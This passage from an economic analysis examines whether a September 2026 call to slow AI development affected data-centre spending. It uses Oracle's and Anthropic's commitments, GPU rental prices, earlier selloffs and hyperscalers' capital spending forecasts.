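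All of these people worked for firms that stood to gain from investors' decisions. IG sells spread bets and similar contracts, which let customers bet on whether prices will rise or fall, and it warns that 69% of its retail accounts lose money on them. It benefits more from trading than from rising prices, so a volatile Monday helped its business. Invesco earns fees on the money it manages, including a very large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, so it has a reason to keep clients calm. Kratz and Carlson also worked for firms that look after clients' investments. D.A. Davidson serves investors and companies that raise money. In 2025, the brokerage Wedbush launched a fund of AI shares that carries Ives's name. Bruun's job was to find investments like the ones he praised.

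These interests mostly favour optimism, which is a reason to give more weight to the warnings from Oerth and Kratz than to their reassurances. Luria's prediction that hyperscalers might stop building also went against the usual interest of a firm that sells investment services to the technology industry.

Brokers and banks made more precise forecasts. *AI Warning สะเทือนหุ้นโครงสร้างพื้นฐาน?* (2026), a Thai report published by bangkokbiznews the day after the selloff, cited brokers who expected the warnings to hurt chip and infrastructure shares in the short term but not to affect profits in 2026 or 2027. They thought the risk would become clearer from 2028, when it would matter more whether the capex was producing revenue and cash from actual use. Good profits in 2027 would therefore fit their forecast but would not resolve their main concern.

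The Swiss bank UBS had forecast slower growth two months before Amodei's essay. According to Reuters' *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, it expected hyperscalers' capex to rise by 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, and then by 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. The growth rates imply the following amounts:

| Year | Capex implied by UBS's forecast | Increase over the previous year |
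|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $382 billion | |
| 2026 | $673 billion | $291 billion |
| 2027 | $841 billion | $168 billion |
| 2028 | $892 billion | $50 billion |

Spending reaches a new record every year in this forecast, but the annual increase shrinks by more than four-fifths between 2026 and 2028. Some fund managers had already reduced their holdings of chip shares by July. UBS's total for 2026 is well below Bank of America's, so their growth rates are easier to compare. For 2027, Bank of America expected growth of 36% and UBS expected 25%. A slowdown to 25% in 2027 would, on its own, be poor evidence that the slowdown call had reduced spending, because UBS had expected that rate before anyone made the call.

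## Evidence of demand and commitments in September 2026

The Oracle results and H100 rental prices that Oerth cited describe the market before Amodei's essay, so they can't show how customers reacted to it. They still matter because a builder with a long queue of paying customers can keep building for some time after new demand weakens.

### Oracle's results and backlog

Oracle (2026) published its results on 10 September, two days before the essay. In the three months to the end of August, its revenue from renting out computing infrastructure rose 121% from a year earlier. Its capital spending rose from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion. It delivered more than 300,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, to its cloud customers.

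Oracle's backlog, meaning signed customer contracts whose revenue it has not yet earned, reached $664 billion, up from $638 billion three months earlier. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, expected about half of the backlog to become revenue within 36 months, according to Wallstreetcn's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's call with analysts. That is about $332 billion, or $111 billion a year, while Oracle forecast total revenue of at least $90 billion for the year to May 2027. Oracle can't earn $111 billion a year from the data centres it already has, so it has to build more capacity to fulfil these contracts. The other half of the backlog depends on what customers can afford from late 2029.

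Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter, but Maxson said they would not affect its capital spending and would bring in no revenue before the 2028 financial year. Under these contracts, customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. This makes the boom harder to measure, because a hyperscaler's capital spending can fall while as many chips as before go into its buildings.

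Maxson expected Oracle's capital spending to reach $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, at least 62% more than the year before. Oracle spent $28.5 billion of that in the first quarter, leaving an average of $21 billion to $22 billion for each of the other three. Oracle gave this guidance before Amodei published his essay, so a drop in its quarterly spending later in the year would be poor evidence that his call for a slowdown had worked.

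### What it cost to rent a chip

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented chips, took these figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The increase surprised people who had expected older chips to get cheaper as newer ones arrived. Akash attributed it to a shortage of chips available without a long contract, and said the market was still tight in September.

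Akash benefits when customers worry about shortages, but Oracle's experience was similar. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that the company had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in the quarter at 20% above the original price, and that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use. Most of the GPUs in those renewals had been running for four years or more, so they were probably older than the H100. Developers are unlikely to train frontier models on chips that old, which suggests that demand was also strong for inference and ordinary business computing. This is better evidence for Oerth's argument than the H100 price.

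GPU rentals have no single market price. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, describes a survey of neoclouds and their customers, while the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average that also includes prices advertised by hyperscalers and marketplaces. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found hyperscalers charging $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour in September, against $1.99 to $6.79 at neoclouds and marketplaces. The price trend also depends on the starting date. On one SemiAnalysis measure, the H100 rental price fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, so the increase since October 2025 recovered only a small part of the earlier decline.

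High rents can result from slow construction as well as from strong demand. The research group Epoch AI looked at both supply and demand in the spring, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Even so, rents in September 2026 are evidence only of a shortage at that time. A company that orders a data centre in response will open it a year or two later, when the market may be different.

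### The $520 billion that Oerth attributed to Anthropic

Oerth said Anthropic planned to invest $520 billion. That figure is probably rounded from the total in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which had appeared by about 8 September.

Anthropic mainly rents compute, and its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Most of the $517 billion is therefore future rent rather than investment by Anthropic, and the construction it supports appears in the capital spending of Amazon, Google and other builders.

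Analysts could not check the details in September. Anthropic published them on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and later amended them. The totals differ because they cover different things:

- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. Of this, $417 billion was for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. The rest was for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
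- Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total of all purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November.

The largest agreements are with the three big cloud companies and SpaceX, which rents out GPUs it owns. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the cloud companies' amounts, and Forlini gives the other two.

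| Counterparty | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | the same |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | access through 2029 |
| Data-centre partners | $125.2 billion | five-year leases, excluding interest |

These rows mix minimums with maximums and come from different versions of the filing, so they do not add up to a meaningful total.

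Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, or $441 billion, of the $630 billion it had committed under seven contracts. If Tully is right, Anthropic would have had to keep most of its commitments even if it intended to slow down. This weakens Oerth's inference from the plan being unchanged four days after the essay.

Anthropic's later commitments are better evidence. The SpaceX agreement began as a commitment of $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Techopedia, and grew through further deals up to October. Around 30 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic began signing leases and purchase commitments for data centres dedicated to its use. Negotiations had probably started well before the essay, but Anthropic still signed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic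 would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

A contract that a customer cannot cancel still depends on the customer's ability to pay. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. It also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, according to Tully. Those holdings alone could cover the obligations due in the first year.

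Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments in later years depends on growth. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Its customers have committed to far less. Herrera and Kahn reported that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, and that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. That should protect it against a disappointing year, but it offers less protection if the forecast itself is too optimistic.

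This uncertainty also affects the cloud companies' backlogs, which include Anthropic's minimum payments. Sean called the $276.2 billion Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a firm floor, but noted that it pays only as the companies deliver capacity. If Anthropic ran short of money, they would probably accept smaller or later payments, since a bankrupt customer would pay even less. All three would also lose money on their stakes in Anthropic.

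Google and the chip designer Broadcom had also agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, one of its data-centre partners, stopped paying, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic failed, Google could therefore lose rent and have to pay lenders at the same time. A large share of the backlogs at several companies depends on the same few AI developers, so investors who add those backlogs up may mistake them for many independent promises.

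### From a plot of land to a working data centre

Even a builder that wanted to stop would keep spending for a while. According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. In a $10 billion data centre, that leaves $2 billion for the land, power supply and building. The table follows such a data centre from start to finish. Apart from the 80% share, the table's figures are assumptions.

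| Stage | Spent by the end of the stage | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power agreements | $0.1 billion | Low: the builder can resell the site |
| Construction | $2 billion | Moderate: an empty building has other uses, but not many |
| Chip order | $2 billion, plus any deposit | Potentially very high, depending on the supplier's terms |
| Installation and opening | $10 billion | Nearly everything: the builder can only sell or rent out the chips |

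Cancelling a project costs the least before construction starts. The last good time to cancel is before ordering the chips, when the builder has spent only a fifth of the total. After that, the cost depends largely on the market. During a shortage, the supplier can sell the chips to someone else and may charge the builder little for cancelling. Cancelling is most expensive in a slump, when many builders want to cancel and the supplier has no other buyers for the chips.

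A builder that has already signed a customer is less free to cancel the building, because it would lose the rent and the customer may claim damages.

Real projects are less orderly than the table. Oracle told analysts that construction in New Mexico was going well while it was still applying for an air permit for the fuel cells that would power the site. At its campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 75% of the planned capacity, and had delivered 131,000 GPUs in the latest quarter. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there while the rest of the campus was unfinished. Opening in stages gives a builder several chances to stop, but the last buildings are usually the hardest to abandon because they share land and power connections the company has already paid for.

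A company's spending can stay high for several quarters after it stops starting new data centres, because the largest payments come last. Suppose a company starts one $10 billion data centre every quarter, and spends $400 million on each in every one of the first five quarters and $8 billion on chips in the sixth. With six projects under way at different stages, it spends $10 billion a quarter. If it then stops starting new projects but finishes the old ones, its spending falls to $9.6 billion in the first quarter, continues to fall by $400 million a quarter until it reaches $8 billion in the fifth, and drops to zero in the sixth.

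For more than a year, this company would appear to have made a modest cut. If it instead stopped buying chips but kept constructing buildings, its spending would fall to $2 billion immediately. Strong capital spending at the end of 2026 would therefore be good evidence that companies had not cancelled chip orders, but weak evidence about how many new projects they had approved since September.

### How much compute a slowdown could free

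The effect of a slowdown on demand also depends on what developers use their compute for. The final training run, which produces the model customers use, takes a small share. Denain and Wu (2026) explained in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI had estimated that of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to final training runs.

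More recently, Anthropic's prospectus showed that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be 27% of the total. Their figure of $9.7 billion for research computing exceeds the total, so it presumably includes other costs.

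The division matters because it determines how much other uses must grow to offset a cut in frontier training. For example, if frontier training used 30% of all compute and developers cut it by half, total demand would fall by 15% unless other uses grew. Those uses would make up the remaining 70%, so they would have to grow by about 21% to fill the gap.

The 30% is an assumption, and the published figures are consistent with very different values. In the table below, the second row applies OpenAI's 10% share for final runs to Anthropic's 73% for research and development. The last row assumes that the leading developers all divide their compute as Anthropic does and use half of the world's supply.

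| What developers cut by half | Share of compute | Fall in demand | Growth elsewhere needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training, as assumed above | 30% | 15% | 21% |
| Final training runs at Anthropic | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| All research and training at Anthropic | 73% | 37% | 135% |
| All research and training at leading developers, as a share of world compute | 37% | 18% | 29% |

Epoch AI estimated that in late 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and that the leading developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Their share may have grown since, because Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Shares of spending are only a rough guide to shares of computing capacity, since developers pay different prices for different chips.

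Limits on research would reduce demand for compute much more than a delay to the next final training run, which would barely affect it. A slowdown that addressed recursive self-improvement could therefore be worse for chip suppliers than one that only postponed new models, unless developers moved the spare compute to inference.

Growth in other uses would offset a fall in training demand less than the table suggests, because construction depends on how fast total demand grows. Suppose an industry with 100 units of capacity had expected all uses to grow by 50%. If training instead falls from 30 units to 15 while other uses grow from 70 to 105, total demand rises by 20%. Builders then add 20 units instead of 50, which is 60% less construction.

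Developers would still owe rent on the capacity they had reserved, so the cloud companies' income would hold up better than orders to their suppliers. The cut would first appear as fewer new contracts with developers.

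## What happened to spending after earlier scares

Chip shares fell much further in January 2025 and in the summer of 2026 than on 14 September. The hyperscalers increased their spending after the first fall and raised their spending plans after the second, which supports the prediction that construction would continue. But companies did cut back in two older cases. Amazon built fewer warehouses after the pandemic, and American telecommunications companies roughly halved their investment after 2000. Both had built more than their customers were using, and there was little sign of that in AI data centres in September 2026.

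### DeepSeek, January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant that the company said used less data and cost a fraction as much as rival services. By 27 January it had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* put the hardware saving at a factor of 11. If a good model needed so few chips, the hyperscalers might have been planning to buy far too many.

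Nvidia's shares fell just under 17% that day, five times their percentage loss on 14 September 2026. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, and Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%.

Spending did not follow share prices down. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these annual totals:

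| Year | Hyperscalers' capex | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | up 35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | up 21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | down 3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | up 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | up 73% |

All the large builders increased capital spending in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* reports rises of 84% at Meta, 74% at Google, 56% at Microsoft and 81% at Amazon's cloud business.

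The companies had committed some of this money before January, so decisions they made later in the year are better evidence. In October, Alphabet raised its 2025 spending forecast from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend about $650 billion that year. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compares this with $359 billion in 2025, an increase of 81%. Axios counts the spending differently from Vanguard.

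Epoch AI found that the capex of five hyperscalers grew by about 72% a year from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025, and Vanguard's figure for 2025 is almost exactly on that trend. Spending might have grown even faster without DeepSeek, but any effect was too small to see in the totals.

It is harder to say why. If every AI task had needed one-eleventh of the hardware, customers would have had to use AI 11 times as much to keep demand for chips level. But the saving applied to one developer's methods, and other developers could copy them and put the spare compute into better models. Demand was also ahead of supply, and a company short of capacity can become much more efficient before it has reason to build less. *Follow the CAPEX*, from Platformonomics, quotes Amazon telling analysts that autumn that electricity might be the industry's bottleneck.

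### Chip shares in June and July 2026

The first big fall of 2026 began when Broadcom reported that sales of its custom AI chips had grown less than investors hoped. Strong employment figures also made investors worry about higher interest rates. On Friday 5 June the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020. American-traded chip makers lost about $1.3 trillion in value, according to Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026).

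The index recovered so quickly that it set a new record on 22 June. It then fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, according to *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026). White's *Semiconductor Stocks Rebound to Lead Stock Recovery* reported that the index lost 29% from the June record to the low on 29 July.

The July fall had several causes. Vlastelica mentioned closer scrutiny of the hyperscalers' spending plans and the spread of open-source models that need less infrastructure, much the same worry as DeepSeek had raised. Some of the selling had little to do with either. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large bets on AI, had to sell billions of dollars of shares to meet its lenders' demands for cash. Bank of America's July survey, which Reuters cited, found that 82% of fund managers considered chip shares the most crowded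 trade in the market, which meant many holders might want to sell at once.

Investors were also worried about how the hyperscalers were paying for construction. Wolf von Rotberg, a strategist at J. Safra Sarasin, noted that the five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was close to turning negative. Jackson (2026) reported in *Why AI and chip stocks are getting beat down* that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion towards its 2026 capex by selling new shares, and that Amazon had issued $152 billion of debt since the start of 2025. Demand for the hyperscalers' bonds had also fallen, from nearly five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice the amount in July.

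Some fund managers had already acted on the idea that spending would grow more slowly. Alexis Bossard of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management had sold chip shares and bought more Amazon. Bossard told Reuters that an end to rising capex would be "a relief for hyperscalers and a negative signal for the semi industry". Luria used the same reasoning two months later to explain why Nvidia fell while Microsoft rose.

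But the companies raised their plans. In the spring the four largest hyperscalers had expected to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* gives their forecasts after the results in late July:

| Company | Spring forecast for 2026 | Forecast after the July results |
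|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $190 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | $130 billion to $145 billion |

Microsoft had forecast $190 billion of capital spending in the spring. If it kept to that, the upper ends of the four companies' forecasts added up to $760 billion, $35 billion more than before share prices fell. Alphabet also expected a "significant increase" in 2027.

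Higher spending did not necessarily buy more computing power. Amazon attributed its extra $20 billion to the rising cost of memory. Von Rotberg estimated that memory now made up 18% of a data centre's cost, up from 2% five years earlier. If the whole $20 billion went to higher prices, Amazon would spend 10% more and get the same number of servers.

The chip index fell 29% from its June record to its July low. By August 17 it had risen 21% from that low, according to Dow Jones' *The Surprising Chip Stock That Led the Sector*. It was still about 14% below the record.

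By mid-September the selloff had tested the four companies' spending plans but hardly their actual spending. They had not yet published results for the July to September quarter, so nobody outside the companies could check whether they had spent what they promised.

### Amazon's warehouses

When the pandemic closed shops in 2020, Amazon's orders jumped, and it roughly doubled its warehouse and delivery network in two years. Its annual reports show that spending on property and equipment, including data centres, rose from $16.9 billion in 2019 to $61.1 billion in 2021. Then shoppers returned to stores, and online sales grew much more slowly.

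In April 2022 Amazon reported its first quarterly loss since 2015. Most of the loss came from its stake in the electric-car maker Rivian, but Amazon also said it had too much warehouse and delivery space, which had added about $2 billion to its costs. The shares fell 14% the next day. Amazon then delayed or cancelled many of its planned warehouses.

Amazon's total spending still rose slightly in 2022, to $63.6 billion, because it was building more data centres while cutting back elsewhere. The total didn't fall until 2023, when it dropped 17% to $52.7 billion, so anyone who followed only the total would have noticed the cutback about a year late. Amazon's $10.9 billion drop was more than twice the $5 billion drop in Vanguard's total for 2023, so the other hyperscalers together probably increased their spending that year.

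Amazon's free cash flow was negative in 2021 and 2022, but it could still borrow. It stopped building because it already had enough space, which it could see in its own warehouses without waiting for a customer to cancel a contract. The pause was short, and in 2024, with AI spending rising fast, Amazon's capex reached a record $83 billion.

### Telecommunications after 2000

The telecommunications boom ended much worse. In the late 1990s, companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre across America because they expected internet traffic to keep growing very fast. A widely repeated claim was that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. After two years, a network built for the growth people claimed would have had room for about 40 times the real traffic.

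Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre at once, so each cable could carry far more data. As with DeepSeek, the industry could do more with the same equipment, but this time demand did not grow fast enough to use the extra capacity, and most of the new fibre lay idle for years.

The Nasdaq fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 to October 2002. Many telecommunications carriers had borrowed heavily and had no other business to support them. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their products, so when carriers failed, the suppliers lost the loans and the sales. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. Once lenders stopped financing the carriers, even those with good plans struggled to build, and American telecommunications investment in 2003 was about half its 2000 level.

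### How September 2026 compares

The table sets the conditions in each case beside those in September 2026.

| Episode | Demand | Spare capacity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Growing fast | Little | Mostly the hyperscalers' own cash |
| June and July 2026 | Growing fast | Little | More borrowing, on worse terms |
| Amazon, 2022 | Growing more slowly | Too many warehouses | Negative free cash flow, but still able to borrow |
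| Telecommunications, 2000 | Growing, but far below forecasts | Most new fibre unused | Lenders withdrew |
| September 2026 | Growing fast, but open to deliberate limits | Little | Much as in July |

September 2026 looks most like July, as expected after only two months. Almost all of Oracle's GPUs were in use, which suggests that builders did not have the empty space that made Amazon stop. The resemblance to telecommunications is in the financing. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back suddenly and turn the capital spending boom into a long bust. Unlike most of the failed carriers, the hyperscalers had large profitable businesses, although several neoclouds and developers did not.

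The scares also had different causes. DeepSeek raised the possibility that each task would need less compute. Customers may then use AI so much more that total demand rises, as Oerth argued about distilled models. The slowdown call raised the possibility that developers or governments would limit how compute was used. A developer that has agreed to delay a training run will not start it just because chips have become cheaper. Customers could still use existing models more, so the DeepSeek precedent remains useful for predicting spending on inference, but it is of very little use for predicting spending on training under a binding limit.

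The closest precedent for government restraint came in July 2026, when New York became the first state to halt construction of large new data centres, with a one-year moratorium. The hyperscalers raised their forecasts about two weeks later. But builders can avoid one state's moratorium by moving to another state, while a federal limit would leave them far fewer places to build.

### Why these cases do not make a rule

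Spending survived the DeepSeek, June and July selloffs, but three cases are weak evidence that it generally survives a scare. Even if each scare had a one-in-three chance of ending the boom, the boom would outlast all three about 30% of the time. The cases were also not really independent, since the same few companies were spending on the same technology, and the June and July falls were only weeks apart.

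There is a larger sample for share prices. Goldstein reports in *Here's what happened after 17 other one-day plunges in semiconductor stocks* that Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat found 17 other days since 2011 on which chip shares fell by at least 6%, and concluded that such falls had usually been good times to buy. But Lee counted recoveries in shares, which can happen whether or not the hyperscalers are spending more. Amazon's case would also fit such a list poorly, because the company had overbuilt before the shares fell.

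The answer also depends on which earlier scares are counted. Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity Investments told Reuters in July that the leading shares of the late 1990s had repeatedly fallen by 20% to 30% and then resumed their climb. Anyone who came to expect a recovery after each fall would have been right several times before being badly wrong in 2000. Telecommunications companies spent more that year than ever before, so six months after the Nasdaq's peak the boom would still have seemed to have survived.

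## What companies spent and planned after the selloff

The hyperscalers barely changed their plans. When they reported results in October 2026, Alphabet and Amazon kept their capital spending forecasts for the year, Meta kept the top of its forecast range, and Microsoft lowered its forecast by about $5 billion, or 3%. Amazon also expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Oracle's September forecast was still its latest at the start of December, because its next quarter ended on 30 November and it usually publishes results about ten days later.

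### Spending up to 30 September

Spending grew very fast in the months around the selloff:

| Company | Period | Capital spending | Same period a year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about $35 billion | up 30% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $51.4 billion | $24.0 billion | up 114% |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $210.7 billion | $115.9 billion | up 82% |
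| Oracle | June to August 2026 | $28.5 billion | $8.5 billion | up 235% |

Microsoft's spending rose by about 10% in three months, from the $41 billion that Huamani (2026) reported for the previous quarter in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*. Alphabet's rose by 14%, from $44.9 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon's figures are its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, both from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin* (2026). Wallstreetcn put Amazon's spending in the latest quarter alone at $75.9 billion.

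These increases are poor evidence about the slowdown call. Only 17 of the 92 days from July to September fell on or after 14 September, and the companies had ordered most of what they paid for in those days much earlier. If a company orders its chips six months before it pays for them, its spending on chips would not fall until the following March, even if it stopped ordering completely on 14 September.

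Accounting differences also make the companies hard to compare. Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases, while the Alphabet and Amazon figures are cash spent on property and equipment. If Microsoft begins a finance lease on a data centre and values the future rent at $5 billion, its reported capital spending rises by $5 billion that quarter, although it will pay the rent over many years. If the landlord finishes the building a month late, the $5 billion may move into the next quarter even though Microsoft's plans haven't changed.

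This probably affected Microsoft's latest figure, which was well below the $50.7 billion analysts had expected. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, blamed late deliveries of data-centre capacity from other companies (Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, 2026). Microsoft also said its cash payments for property and equipment had grown faster than its total capital spending, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total (Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期*, 2026).

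### The forecasts for 2026

Forecasts are more useful than past spending, because the companies published new ones about six weeks after the selloff and could have lowered them.

| Company | Forecast before 14 September | Latest forecast | Year covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $175 billion | about $170 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | unchanged | 2026 |
| Amazon | $220 billion | unchanged | 2026 |
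| Meta | $130 billion to $145 billion | up to $145 billion | 2026 |
| Oracle | $90 billion to $95 billion | next update due in December | year to May 2027 |

In the spring, Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in 2026. Huamani reported that in July Hood called this plan unchanged, but that an accounting change would reduce the stated figure to about $175 billion. About $15 billion of the $20 billion difference between the spring forecast and the $170 billion Hood gave in October therefore came from the accounting change, not from a cut in planned spending.

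The same correction applies to the four companies' combined forecasts. In July, the upper ends added up to $760 billion counting Microsoft's as $190 billion, or $745 billion under the new accounting. In October they added up to $740 billion, so the real reduction was about $5 billion, or 0.7%, all of it from Microsoft.

Microsoft's spending last quarter was $5.5 billion below analysts' expectations, which is close to the $5 billion it cut. If analysts' estimates were close to what Microsoft had planned to spend, the late deliveries could explain the whole cut, and the money would be spent in 2027 instead. Hood also expected spending to rise above $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, which would be odd if Microsoft were trying to slow down.

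Alphabet has to increase its spending sharply to reach its forecast. It spent $132 billion from January to September, so it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that the company confirmed its forecast on 28 October, four weeks into the final quarter.

Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for 2026 implies the opposite. Amazon spent $210.7 billion in the 12 months to September, which include the last quarter of 2025. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts its spending for all of 2025 at $128 billion. Spending was rising that year, so the last quarter probably accounted for a quarter to a third of the total, or $32 billion to $43 billion. Amazon would then have spent $168 billion to $179 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which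 leaves only $41 billion to $52 billion for the last three.

| Company | July to September | Implied for October to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | just over $50 billion | up about 11% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $63 billion to $73 billion | up 23% to 42% |
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $41 billion to $52 billion | down 31% to 46% |
| Total | $172.5 billion | $154 billion to $175 billion | between down 11% and up 1% |

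Amazon may exceed its $220 billion forecast for the year. If it spent as much in the last quarter as in the one before, its total would be $244 billion to $255 billion. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, repeated the forecast on 29 October, when he should have known roughly how much equipment would arrive before the end of the year. Amazon may instead have received and paid for an unusually large amount of equipment in the summer.

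Amazon has kept the same annual spending forecast since July, which it set before Amodei wrote his essay. If its spending drops sharply at the end of 2026, the drop will follow from that forecast, though it would look like a response to the slowdown call.

### Plans for 2027

Forecasts for 2027 are a better test, because companies can still change much of that spending. Wallstreetcn reported that Amazon expected its capital spending to "increase significantly" in 2027. Alphabet had used almost the same words in July, and in October its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised more detail with the next results. Gerut wrote that Alphabet's spending was expected to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, but did not attribute the second figure to the company. Microsoft expected its free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027, which limits its spending but lets it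 spend more as its income grows.

Outside projections of spending by all five hyperscalers had hardly changed. At the end of October, Ma cited projections of nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The 2026 figure is almost the same as Bank of America's estimate from before the selloff. The 2027 figure implies growth of about 25%, compared with the bank's 36%, but a round number that covers four years is weak evidence that anyone had lowered a forecast. It is also hard to reconcile with the $300 billion for Alphabet, which would account for $100 billion of the $200 billion increase and leave only $100 billion for the other four companies together.

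If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, suppliers' sales to these companies would stop growing after 2027. Other forecasts were higher. The European Central Bank cited forecasts that America's biggest technology companies would spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). If that total covers the same five companies from 2026 onwards, they would have to average about $1.18 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. On 24 September, ten days after the selloff, Morgan Stanley expected cloud companies worldwide to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to a headline linked in Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

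Amazon's plans depend on continued growth in demand. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, had risen 39.3% from a year earlier to an annual rate of $184 billion. Jassy expected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double AWS's sales in two years. If sales grew by only 20% a year, they would rise 44% in that time, and Amazon would have built far more than its customers needed.

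Some of Amazon's figures support Ashley Oerth's argument that cheaper models lead to more use. Amazon's Bedrock service lets businesses use models from many developers. Wallstreetcn reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending on it by the 500 largest American companies had grown about sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but if those companies' use grew in line with everyone else's, they were paying about 60% less per token. Cheaper tokens may need less compute, so demand for chips may have grown by much less than 17-fold.

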